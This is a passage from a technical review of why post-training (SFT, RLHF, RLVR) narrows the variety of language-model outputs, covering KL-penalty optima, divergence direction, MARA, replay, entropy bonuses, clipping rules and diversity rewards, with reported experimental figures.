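1. Before pretraining, another model adds short tags to each passage for features such as topic, location and people. The new model learns to produce the tags and then the text.
2. During SFT, the examples contain tags too, but almost none of the training signal comes from predicting them. The model learns to answer well given the tags and mostly keeps its earlier habits in choosing them.
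3. At sampling time, the model writes tags first (for example, "LOCATION:Baghdad") and then an answer that fits them.

An ordinary base model with 2.5 billion parameters had an average entropy of 8.56 over the eight story features. Standard SFT lowered this to 6.88, while the tagged model reached 8.30 after SFT, closing about 85% of the gap. Average accuracy on reasoning and knowledge tests was almost the same, at 62.3% with tags and 62.4% without. When the tagged model skipped the tags at sampling time, its entropy dropped to 7.01. Adding tags only during SFT produced about as little variety as standard SFT, so developers cannot apply the method to an existing model. Springer and colleagues tested models of up to 2.5 billion parameters and did no preference training after SFT, so it is unclear whether the variety would survive DPO or RLHF.

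### What raters reward

Preference training narrows a model's outputs in a way that better SFT coverage would not prevent. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang and colleagues found that human raters tend to prefer answers that have high probability under base models, even when the alternatives are equally correct, which they call typicality bias. Skobelev and colleagues point out that a reward model that predicts the raters perfectly will inherit this bias.

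Suppose the learned reward is an answer's quality plus α times the logarithm of its reference probability. For equally good answers, the policy that best balances this reward against a KL penalty of strength β raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them. If one answer was five times as likely as another and α equals β, it becomes 25 times as likely. Without the bias toward likely text (α = 0), the ratio would stay at five. More ratings from the same raters would estimate α more precisely but would not remove the bias. Familiar text is often easier to read, so part of the raters' preference for it may be a fair judgement of quality.

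Reward models also have trouble when people's tastes differ. *Artificial Hivemind* had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to 50 open-ended prompts, and 25 people compare each of 500 pairs. It checked how well six leading reward models and four model judges matched the average ratings. Their agreement with those ratings fell markedly for answers of similar quality and for answers on which the raters disagreed most. Some of this drop is statistical, because when answers differ little in quality, noise accounts for most of the variation in ratings and lowers any correlation. A fair benchmark would be how well half of the raters' scores predict the other half's on the same answers.

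Even so, the finding matters for training, which can turn a slight difference in score into a strong preference.

### Repetition within and between models

Most of *Artificial Hivemind* is about generation, with prompts drawn from about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. The researchers sampled 50 answers from each model for 100 of these prompts, and the main analysis covers 25 models. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to a prompt had an average embedding similarity above 0.8.

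Responses from different models were nearly as similar to one another, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models returned the same motto word for word, though models from one developer may share much of their training. The researchers suggest shared data or training on other models' outputs as causes, but they tested neither. If models also make the same errors, using one to check another will catch fewer of them.

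As with the time metaphors, part of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues raise a similar problem with another of the measurements. For each prompt, the Hivemind researchers took the 50 most similar answers and found that they came from about 8 of the 25 models on average. The number would be 1 if each model had its own distinct style, and about 22 if the models were indistinguishable and the 50 answers were in effect a random draw. Eight is between the two, and it is difficult to call it high or low without a comparable figure for 25 human writers.

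### Asking for variety

If the other answers are still available to the model, a different prompt may bring them out. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several answers and their probabilities, such as five jokes and how likely each one is. They reason that a model giving its most typical response to a request for a distribution will produce a range of jokes, rather than the one joke it favors when asked for a single joke. In creative writing, they reported 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting.

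In a related test, Springer and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models for several different stories in one conversation, without requesting probabilities. The stories became more varied, but remained less varied than those of the base models.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their requests for metaphors. One, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, raised the effective rank of a single model's answers from 17.4 to 28.9. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which the answers' embeddings vary. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled. The rewordings clearly made the dominant idea less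 common, but it is less clear that they brought in new ones.

After post-training, prompting a model to adopt another view can also stop working. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, distinguish a model's default view from its steerability, meaning its ability to adopt another view on request. They trained models to favour one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism, using everyday dilemmas with a reasonable answer for each side. They then tested the models on new questions, including some about work and family, topics they had left out of training.

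With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first epoch. As training continued, they also became less steerable, meaning they were worse at following an explicit instruction to take the other side. DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1 had the same two effects, and the loss of steerability was greater when training constrained the model less tightly to stay close to its starting point. This loss came later when the models answered in their own words, so some could still argue for a view they no longer selected from a list.

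Few of the failures were refusals. In most cases, the model could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view. Training on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost steerability and left the model's default answers mostly unchanged. The experiments deliberately used one-sided training, which ordinary post-training rarely resembles, but they show that a narrow default and a lost ability to give other views on request are separate problems. A test with neutral prompts would detect only the narrow default.

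### How far RLHF is to blame

Mode collapse can occur without RLHF. Supervised training alone produced it in text-davinci-002, in Olmo's Think line and in the story experiments of Springer and colleagues. The losses in the Olmo table cannot be used to divide responsibility among the training stages, because each stage can only remove variety that earlier stages left. DPO removed about 37% of the variety that Instruct still had and about 11% of what Think still had. If DPO had come first, it might have looked like the main cause in both lines.

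The direct evidence that RLHF itself reduces variety is narrower than RLHF's reputation suggests. Kirk and colleagues found that it reduced variety in summaries but not in instruction following. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, RLHF narrowed the model, but so did SFT and DPO when the training signal favoured one side. This suggests that the narrowing came more from the signal than from the method.

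Better data could restore lost variety more easily in SFT than in RLHF. A supervised model moves towards the variety of its examples, so developers can in principle supply more representative ones. A reward model that has learned typicality bias will keep scoring familiar answers higher however many ratings it receives, and optimisation then amplifies that bias. It is uncertain how much this adds to the loss of variety in practice. A clean test would use several preference methods to train models from the same supervised checkpoint to equal quality, then count the different acceptable answers each model still gives.

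## KL penalties and the distributions they aim at

Developers often do not maximise reward alone. RLHF usually adds a penalty that ties the policy to the reference policy, and many RLVR methods do the same, although some recent ones drop it. With π for the policy in training and π₀ for the reference policy, the objective is

J(π) = E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here R(y) is the reward for answer y, the average runs over answers drawn from π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Many policies can be optimal for reward alone, some varied and some not, but this objective has exactly one optimal policy. The rewards, the reference probabilities and β determine how varied that policy is.

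### Deriving the optimum

Let

G(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives R(y) = β ln G(y) − β ln π₀(y) + β ln Z. Putting this in place of R(y) in the objective cancels the terms with π₀ and leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ G)

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible policy is G. Training with a KL penalty therefore trains the policy to match a target distribution, and if that target has one mode, a perfectly trained policy will too. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common settings often specify such a target.

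Their main tool is the ratio between two answers under G. Z cancels, which leaves

ln( G(y₁) / G(y₂) ) = ln( π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) ) + ( R(y₁) − R(y₂) ) / β

### How β turns small gaps into large ones

If two answers have the same reference probability, their relative probability in the target distribution depends only on β and the difference in their rewards. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer e¹⁰⁰ times likelier, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³.

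Much smaller reward gaps can also concentrate the distribution when β is small. Suppose four answers have equal reference probability, and one scores 0.91 while the others score 0.90. The best answer gets 27% of the probability at β = 0.1, 48% at β = 0.01 and 99.99% at β = 0.001. The effective number of answers stays at 4.0 at β = 0.1 and falls to about 3.6 at β = 0.01.

When the reference probabilities differ as well, β determines which answer is more likely. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, an answer with reward 0.75 has a reference log-probability of −4.05, and one with reward 1.0 has −5.95. The two are equally likely when β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132.

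| β | Likelier answer | By a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reward term | Reward 0.75 | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | Reward 0.75 | 1.9 |
| 0.132 | Neither | 1 |
| 0.05 | Reward 1.0 | 22 |
| 0.01 | Reward 1.0 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ |

In the simulation, the more probable of the two answers did change between the policies trained at β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. Each answer keeps at least a tenth of the pair's combined probability as long as β is above roughly 0.06, but a β that high also leaves more probability on poor answers.

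Huang and colleagues prove a general version for strategies. If the best strategy's reward exceeds the runner-up's by enough, relative to β, the optimum gives the best strategy nearly all the probability. This holds for KL penalties and for Jensen–Shannon (JS) penalties, which average the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. With a KL penalty, a strategy that starts with 1% of the probability ends with at least 99% if its reward beats all the others by 9.2β. At β = 0.001 that lead is 0.0092, and a reward model could easily be off by that much. Huang and colleagues' GRPO runs with KL and JS penalties also ended in an abrupt loss of accuracy.

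### Equal rewards preserve the reference's proportions

In RLVR, all correct answers usually have the same reward, so the reward term in the ratio is zero and two correct answers keep their reference ratio for any β. In the earlier example, the correct answers A and B started with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, and the wrong answer C with 0.4. Without a penalty, B's share of the correct answers shrank as accuracy rose. The optimum with a KL penalty keeps A and B at five to one, and their probabilities approach 5/6 and 1/6 as β approaches zero.

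GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure, because the optimum never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. If the reference policy favours one correct answer over another by 1,000 to 1, so will the optimum. But the optimum loses none of the reference policy's variety among correct answers.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same limit as a filter: as β falls towards zero, the target becomes the reference policy restricted to correct answers. If the reference policy is right with probability a, the target's accuracy is

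a exp(1/β) / (1 − a + a exp(1/β))

The same β therefore has very different effects on different tasks. At β = 0.3, a reference policy that is right half the time gives a target accuracy of 97%, while one that is right 1% of the time gives only 22%.

Training often ends far from this target. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. Across different β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed to a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model favoured. The target preserves the starting model's ratio between the two answers, so it cannot explain why some runs settled on 2. Sampling noise and feedback probably contributed.

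One reason is that a small β gives the optimum very little advantage. In the example of A, B and C, the KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.51 for the filtered target and 0.69 for a policy that always answers A. Both are always correct, so the filtered target scores 0.18β higher on the objective. At β = 0.001, that has the same effect as an accuracy difference of 0.018 percentage points.

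Dymetman gives a second reason, that the model may be unable to represent the target. In his toy example, a policy writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The policy's choice of third token depends only on the second, so it cannot reproduce all nine correct sequences in the right proportions, but it can repeat one token three times. At β = 0.2, the three sequences of this kind held 97% of the probability, and at β = 0.1 a single one did. The filtered target had an effective number of about seven sequences. Language models are far more flexible than this toy policy, and it is unclear how closely they can match such targets.

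### Full support is not variety

Some researchers nevertheless use KL penalties to prevent collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a generator to write faulty reasoning steps that a reward model fails to detect, while the reward model learns to catch them. It adds a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to both objectives, and describes this regularisation as a way to avoid mode collapse.

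G gives positive probability to every answer that had positive probability under the reference policy. This is one possible argument for the KL penalty, but the probability can be too small to matter. Someone who had drawn a billion answers per second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have seen an answer with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰.

Juneja and colleagues prove that under their regularised objectives the game has a single equilibrium and suitable optimisers converge to it. An equilibrium can be unique without being varied, since G is unique at every β. Their main result, an average gain of 3.4 percentage points in the accuracy of models guided by the reward model, doesn't measure how many kinds of error the generator still writes.

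Any language model that uses a softmax gives every possible text some probability, whether or not its training included a KL penalty. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can still miss most of the correct solutions to a problem. Its benchmark, ModeBench, uses programs to check whether an answer is correct and which solution it represents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made 512 attempts at each of 32 Python problems per difficulty level. The problems had several hundred distinct solutions on average, and the model found between one and four.

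### Does the direction of the penalty matter?

The usual penalty is the reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀). Researchers often call it mode-seeking and call the forward divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), mass-covering, because the forward divergence grows without limit as the policy's probability of giving one of the reference policy's answers approaches zero. GX-Chen and colleagues accept this description when the model is too simple to match its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. A sufficiently flexible model can match both peaks by minimising either divergence.

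They also derive the optimum for reward with a forward KL penalty:

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − R(y))

Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Correct answers with equal rewards again keep the probability ratio they had under the reference policy. If an answer's reward is Δ below the best, its probability is less than βπ₀(y)/Δ. This bound shrinks with β, so a weak forward penalty also concentrates the policy on the best answer.

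The two penalties differ in how rare they make the other answers. Suppose four answers have equal reference probability, one has a reward 0.1 higher than the rest, and β = 0.001. The forward penalty leaves each of the other three with a probability of about 0.25%, while the reverse penalty leaves them with about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The best answer has more than 99% in both cases, so the effective number of answers is close to 1. But an answer with probability 0.25% has a 47% chance of appearing at least once in 256 attempts, so the direction of the penalty could make a large difference to pass@256.

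**DPH-RL.** In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) blame reverse KL for lost variety and propose DPH-RL, which uses forward KL or JS divergence instead. They first sample eight answers to each training problem from the starting model. For Llama 3.1, problems with at least six correct answers go into a "near-perfect" set. The model trains on the other problems with reward and no KL penalty. On the near-perfect set, it trains without reward and is only penalized for diverging from the starting model, which they estimate using stored correct answers. For forward KL, this amounts to supervised training on the starting model's correct solutions.

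They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write SQL queries and tested it on the same benchmark (Bird), on another SQL benchmark (Spider) and on mathematics. The table gives percentages, and its mathematics column averages pass@k over six benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64.

| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
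| None (starting model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no KL | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Forward and reverse KL perform almost equally well on Bird. Forward KL does better on tasks outside the training data, where its advantage mostly reflects skills the model retained. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of KL direction, because the reverse-KL run applied both the reward and the penalty to every problem.

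A better test in the same paper keeps the split between the two sets and varies the divergence along a scale from reverse to forward. Pass@16 on Spider rose steadily from 80.1% near the reverse end to 85.7% for forward KL. Direction and strength are still hard to separate, because with the same coefficient, forward KL pushes a stored answer's probability up with constant force, while the push from the intermediate divergences weakens as the answer becomes rare.

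Li and colleagues also tested variety more directly, with a model they had built to write SQL in five styles. Across 32 samples per question, most outputs were in one style after training with reverse KL, while training with forward KL preserved several styles. If this test used the same two set-ups as the main comparison, it has the same confound.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also attributes collapse to reverse KL, but its method, DMPO, does not preserve the reference policy's distribution. For each group of sampled answers, DMPO sets target probabilities proportional to exp(R/α), where R is the reward and α is a temperature. It then computes the policy's relative preference for each answer from the average log-probability per token, and adds the mean squared difference between these preferences and the targets to the GRPO loss. Squared error is symmetric, so it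 has no forward or reverse direction.

The target also spreads probability less evenly than it appears to. If the two distributions match, the log-probabilities of two answers of equal length L differ by L/α times their difference in reward. A KL-penalised optimum with β = α/L and equal reference probabilities gives the same difference. With α = 1 and answers of 400 tokens, roughly the length that DMPO produced, the equivalent β is 0.0025. A reward gap of 0.01 then makes the higher-reward answer about 55 times as likely as the other.

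DMPO was tested on optimisation problems such as finding short routes. Each solution was scored against a conventional solver's, and invalid solutions scored zero. DMPO scored 43.9% on text problems, against 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on problems with images, against 38.4%. Solution quality improved, but these scores do not show that the model finds more kinds of solution. The DMPO policy had lower entropy than the GRPO policy during training. Replacing squared error with JS divergence gave a score of 38.6%, barely above GRPO's 38.4%, which makes it less likely that covering more modes explains the gain.

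The three groups disagree about theory more than about results. For a model that can represent the target, GX-Chen and colleagues disprove the claim that reverse KL by itself forces a policy onto one solution. But their analysis of forward KL covers a penalty combined with reward on the same prompts. DPH-RL removes the reward from the prompts where it applies forward KL, so its results don't contradict their analysis.

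The direction of the KL divergence can also matter when the model cannot represent the target. In Dymetman's toy example, the policy that minimised forward KL from the filtered target still gave varied answers, but only 39% were correct, compared with 35% for the reference policy. Minimising reverse KL with a small β produced a policy that was almost always correct but gave only one answer. A fair test on language models would use the same prompts and rewards for both directions and compare them at equal accuracy.

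### Mode-anchored rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the rewards so that the optimum becomes varied. Their method, mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), works on each batch of sampled answers:

1. Choose a threshold τ above which an answer counts as good.
2. Among the good answers, take the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z.
3. Give every good answer y the new reward R(z) + β( ln π₀(z) − ln π₀(y) ).
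4. Leave the rewards of all other answers unchanged, and train with the KL penalty as usual.

A good answer that is rare under the reference policy gets a bonus that exactly offsets its rarity. With the new reward, π₀(y) exp(R/β) becomes π₀(z) exp(R(z)/β), which is the same for every good answer. In the earlier example, with β = 0.05 and τ = 0.75, the anchor is the answer with reward 0.75. The other answer's reward changes from 1.0 to 0.75 + 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.845, which makes the two answers equally likely.

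MARA's drawback, which the example also shows, is that it ignores differences in quality above the threshold τ. It also removes the reference policy's influence there, so if a reward model mistakenly scores a bizarre text above τ, the target gives that text the same probability as a sensible answer. The target is uniform over individual texts above τ, so a solution that can be worded in many ways still gets more probability than one that can't.

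In the task with answers 1 and 2, many MARA runs learned to give both about equally often. The results on larger tasks are weaker. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on chat requests with a reward model and counted distinct kinds of answer. The starting model averaged 4.01 and GRPO 3.96, so there was little collapse to correct. MARA reached 4.14 with reverse KL and 4.62 with forward KL, with standard errors of about 0.25. MARA did not improve on GRPO in a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning.

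In one search for drug-like molecules, MARA found 6,834 unique molecules above a quality threshold, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, REINVENT. MARA's molecules covered fewer structurally distinct groups (59 compared with 67), though its group count varied widely between runs. This is consistent with a target distribution that spreads probability over individual molecules rather than over groups.

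### When the reference policy is a poor guide

A KL penalty can preserve variety only if the reference policy has some. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested this by training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with six values of the penalty's weight, β, from 0.001 to 0.3. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. They measured the probability that two correct answers to the same problem represent different solutions.

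In PantryPlan, the model chooses ingredients for a snack that meets nutritional limits. The starting model already had a diversity of 0.91. At β = 0.3, the trained model reached 0.93 and solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. In MathIR, the model chooses a sequence of algebraic operations that isolates x. The model trained with the same β had a diversity of only 0.10 and solved 20.7% of problems within eight attempts. Dymetman's formula suggests that this may be because a strong penalty keeps the target distribution's accuracy low when the starting model rarely solves a problem.

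Their alternative, replay, stores one example of each new correct solution the model finds to a training problem, up to 16 per problem. Each update then adds supervised training on the stored solutions to one problem, weighted equally. This breaks the feedback loop of ordinary training, because the model keeps training on a stored solution even if it has stopped producing that solution.

With replay, pass@8 on MathIR was 81.6%, but diversity was only 0.04. On PantryPlan, replay's pass@8 of 79.7% was close to the KL penalty's, but its diversity of 0.56 was far lower. Averaged across ModeBench's domains, adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised pass@8 by 34 percentage points and diversity by 0.29 in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and by 28 points and 0.13 in a 3-billion-parameter model. Replay used the same number of new samples but required extra computation for the stored ones.

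Replay is closely related to DPH-RL's forward KL, since both train the model to reproduce stored correct answers. DPH-RL stores answers from the starting model, so it trains the model to keep answering as the starting model did. Replay also stores solutions the model finds later and weights them all equally, which can make a solution more likely even if the starting model rarely used it. When d'Aliberti and colleagues instead weighted stored solutions by how often the model had found them, the model produced 0.32 fewer extra solutions per problem in eight attempts than with equal weights, while pass@8 was about the same.

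Replay cannot store a solution that the model never finds, and it can balance solutions only if a program can distinguish them. Ordinary mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, so all correct derivations count as one solution and the program stores a single example. Replay still helped on AMC23, a set of competition problems, where Dr. GRPO lowered pass@32 from 87.5% to 76.7% and replay brought it back to 85.0%. Part of the benefit therefore comes from rehearsing any correct answer, even without balancing different ones.

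## Entropy bonuses, clipping rules and rewards for difference

Unlike a KL penalty, an entropy bonus does not depend on how varied the reference policy is. It adds the policy's own entropy to the objective, with a weight α:

J(π) = E[R(y)] + α H(π)

The entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference is the uniform distribution u instead of π₀. With N possible outputs, KL(π ‖ u) = ln N − H(π), so raising the entropy lowers the divergence from u by the same amount. Replacing π₀ with u in the KL-regularised optimum gives each output a probability proportional to exp(R(y)/α).

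This helps rare correct answers. In the earlier example, the correct answers A and B started at 50% and 10%, and a KL penalty would preserve that ratio. With an entropy bonus at α = 0.5, each ends with about 47%. The wrong answer C still gets 6%, which matters more in a language model, where wrong answers vastly outnumber right ones. Training software usually applies the bonus to each next-token distribution, over a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens. Suppose one token has a reward of 1 and 100,000 others have 0. At α = 0.05 the good token gets 99.98% of the probability, but at α = 0.1 it gets only 18%.

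Real training runs are similarly sensitive to the weight of the entropy bonus. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect on entropy, while 0.01 made it explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy over the other runs. An adaptive version applies the bonus only when entropy is below a target, and raises the weight for as long as entropy stays there.

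### Entropy in the wording

Even a well-tuned bonus can raise token entropy without adding a new strategy. For example, two policies might each write 200-token solutions. The first chooses evenly among four strategies with its first token, then writes each solution in fixed words, so its entropy averages 0.007 per token. The second always uses the same strategy but chooses evenly between two synonyms at 20 points, so its entropy averages 0.069 per token, ten times as high.

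Yu and colleagues state the general rule that the entropy among valid solutions equals the entropy over strategies plus the average entropy within a strategy. An entropy bonus rewards both equally, and a long answer has many more places to vary the wording than to change the strategy.

### Why entropy falls

For a small update that changes each token's logit by Δz, the change in entropy is approximately

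ΔH ≈ −Cov( ln π(v), Δz(v) )

where the covariance runs over tokens v drawn from the policy. Entropy falls when the update favours tokens that are already likely. Under the ordinary policy gradient, Δz is the learning rate η times the token's probability times its advantage. If A, B and C were single tokens, the first update would lower entropy by about 0.017η. If only B, the rare one, were correct, it would raise entropy by about 0.019η.

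Cui and colleagues measured this covariance while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It stayed positive throughout and was larger on easy problems, where likely answers tend to be right. Across 11 base models from four families, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. Yu and colleagues later used the formula to predict whether entropy would rise or fall between checkpoints, and their predictions were right in 42 of 44 cases.

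Cui and colleagues also fitted the curve R = −a exp(H) + b, where R is accuracy and H is entropy. They concluded that models gain accuracy by losing entropy, and that accuracy reaches a ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero. This conclusion is much less certain than the covariance formula. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) used an adaptive bonus to hold entropy near its starting level and accuracy still improved, so the curve describes runs without entropy control.

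### What clipping does

GRPO takes clipping from an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Developers typically make several updates on each batch of sampled answers, and clipping limits how far they push a token's probability before drawing a new batch. Let r be the token's current probability divided by its probability when the batch was sampled. Clipping stops the push once r exceeds 1 + ε_high if the advantage is positive, or once r falls below 1 − ε_low if it is negative. Both ε values are commonly 0.2.

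Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) prove in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that these two limits have opposite effects on entropy, compared with the same update without clipping. The proof assumes that one token dominates each next-token distribution, which is usually true of language models. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps.

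The limits then mostly affect rare tokens. A token with 95% of the probability can't rise by a fifth, but a token with 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%. If the rare token belongs to a correct answer, clipping stops its rise there, so the dominant token keeps more of its lead and entropy ends up lower. If it belongs to a wrong answer, clipping stops its fall at 0.8%, which leaves more probability outside the dominant token and keeps entropy higher.

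To separate the effect of clipping from that of learning, Park and colleagues trained models on random rewards, which gave the models nothing to learn. With both limits at 0.2, entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, so the upper limit, which lowers entropy, has a stronger effect than the lower limit, which raises it. The researchers also made copies of a Qwen model after one update on real rewards and ran the next update with no limits, only the upper limit, only the lower limit, or both. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015, and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006.

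Clip-Higher, introduced with DAPO, raises the upper clipping limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. This lets the probability of rare tokens in correct answers rise further on each batch, whether or not those tokens lead to a different strategy. When Park and colleagues removed the upper limit, average pass@32 on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.5% to 58.5%, while accuracy with one attempt barely changed (38.0% to 38.2%). Removing the lower limit instead reduced the two figures to 50.2% and 35.6%. All these figures are averages over three runs, which differed by several points.

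### Intervening on a few tokens

Cui and colleagues propose to act only on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. They score each token in a batch by

(ln π(y) − average ln π) × (A(y) − average A)

In the first training step of a Qwen model, tokens scored 0.003 on average, but the top 0.02% averaged 5.65. **Clip-Cov** randomly selects up to 0.02% of the batch's tokens from those scoring between 1 and 5 and leaves them out of the update. **KL-Cov** adds a KL penalty to the highest-scoring 0.02% to 0.2% of tokens, measured against the policy that sampled the batch rather than the reference policy.

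Cui and colleagues explain the scores mainly through likely tokens with high advantages, but the tokens that Clip-Cov removes are probably rare tokens in wrong answers. A log-probability cannot exceed zero. With an average token entropy of 0.37, the starting level in Jin and colleagues' Qwen model, even a certain token is only 0.37 above the average log-probability. The largest possible GRPO advantage in a group of eight is about 2.65, so such a token scores at most 0.37 × 2.65, just under 1, and is not removed. A rare token in a wrong answer can score far higher. Clip-Cov would then work much like a stricter lower clipping limit. Measurements by Yu and colleagues fit this reading. For every method except GTPO, where ties make the figure imprecise, the highest-scoring 1% of tokens accounted for over 70% of the positive covariance in wrong answers and under 13% in right ones.

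Other methods select tokens by their entropy. *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds an entropy term to the advantage, so that tokens chosen at uncertain points get more credit. The gradient does not pass through that term, so the method does not directly increase entropy. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) instead puts a KL penalty on tokens where the model is already almost certain, and a stronger one where the covariance is also high. Both papers report better reasoning, which suggests that the gains do not depend on choosing one particular set of tokens.

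Jin and colleagues compared most of these methods on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on mathematics. The accuracy column and the first pass@64 column show averages over five mathematics benchmarks, and the last column shows the average of one coding benchmark and one instruction-following benchmark.

| Method | Token entropy | Accuracy, one attempt (%) | Pass@64 (%) | Pass@64 outside mathematics (%) |
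| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 52.5 |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 49.3 |
| Adaptive bonus | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 51.1 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 51.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 | 51.6 |
| Entropy added to advantage | 0.017 | 45.5 | 71.0 | 50.7 |
| Random dropping | 0.058 | 44.9 | 73.1 | 51.9 |

Entropy varies by a factor of about 30 across the methods, while accuracy stays within two points. The methods that keep entropy high gain two to five points of pass@64 in mathematics but lose a little in other domains. "Random dropping", which ignores a small random share of tokens with positive advantages, matches Clip-Cov's accuracy without computing any covariance, though Clip-Cov has a higher pass@64 in mathematics.

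KL-Cov comes last in Jin and colleagues' comparison, but Cui and colleagues found it the most accurate on average. In their 32-billion-parameter model, it reached 52.2%, against 50.3% for Clip-Cov, 47.2% for Clip-Higher and 45.8% for GRPO.

Entropy may matter more for how reliable a model's confidence is. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised the probabilities of both right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap between them. A small entropy bonus reduced this overconfidence, and a negative bonus made it worse.

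### Accuracy does not follow entropy

The six-method comparison by Yu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy in the 3-billion-parameter model (27.8%) and one of the lowest final entropies. KL-Cov had the best average accuracy in the 7-billion-parameter model (35.7%). The two models trained with GTPO had almost no token entropy but still solved 61% and 71% of the problems in MATH500, a standard mathematics test.

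Their count of strategies tests the remedies more directly. GRPO kept 94.2% of the effective number of correct strategies in the smaller model and 89.6% in the larger. KL-Cov kept slightly more, at 94.8% and 92.3%. DAPO, which combines Clip-Higher with other changes, kept 91.1% and 88.8%, less than GRPO. Each setting was run only once, so these differences could be noise, but they provide no evidence that Clip-Higher protects strategies.

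One run failed outright when the larger model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and did not recover. (The paper's results table lists 72.8% for the checkpoint at step 3,600, without explaining the difference.) Answers ran to the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. GRPO provides almost no training signal once nearly every answer is wrong. Clip-Cov could not help the model recover because most updates in this period contained no tokens for it to remove.

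The failure is not typical of Clip-Cov. Jin and colleagues used it without trouble, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report on training AI agents, describes a run in which Clip-Cov held entropy between about 0.73 and 0.64 after earlier attempts to control it had failed. But steady entropy is weak evidence that a run has avoided this kind of failure. Answer length and the share of finished answers are better warning signs.

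### Rewarding differences in meaning

A more direct approach is to reward answers for differing from one another in content. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, do this with a method called DARLING:

1. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt.
2. A classifier decides, for each pair, whether the two answers mean the same thing, and the method groups them accordingly.
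3. Each answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it. If two of four jokes about programming rely on the same pun, those two score 2/3 and the others score 1.
4. The reward is quality multiplied by diversity, and the advantage is this reward minus the group average.

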